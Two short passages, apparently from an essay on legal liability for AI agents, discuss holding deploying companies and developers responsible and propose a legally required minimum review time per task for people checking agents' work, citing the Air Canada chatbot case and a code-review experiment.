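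It makes sense to hold companies that deploy AI agents liable, since they decide what the agents may do and how many people review the results. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Developers may also have to answer for failures. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

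Widen and Koopman's minimum period could also protect people who review an agent's work, if the law measured the period in minutes per task. In the experiment on silent defects in code, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they missed it. A legislature could make the employer alone liable for a missed error if the employer had given the reviewer less time than careful reviewers needed in tests.
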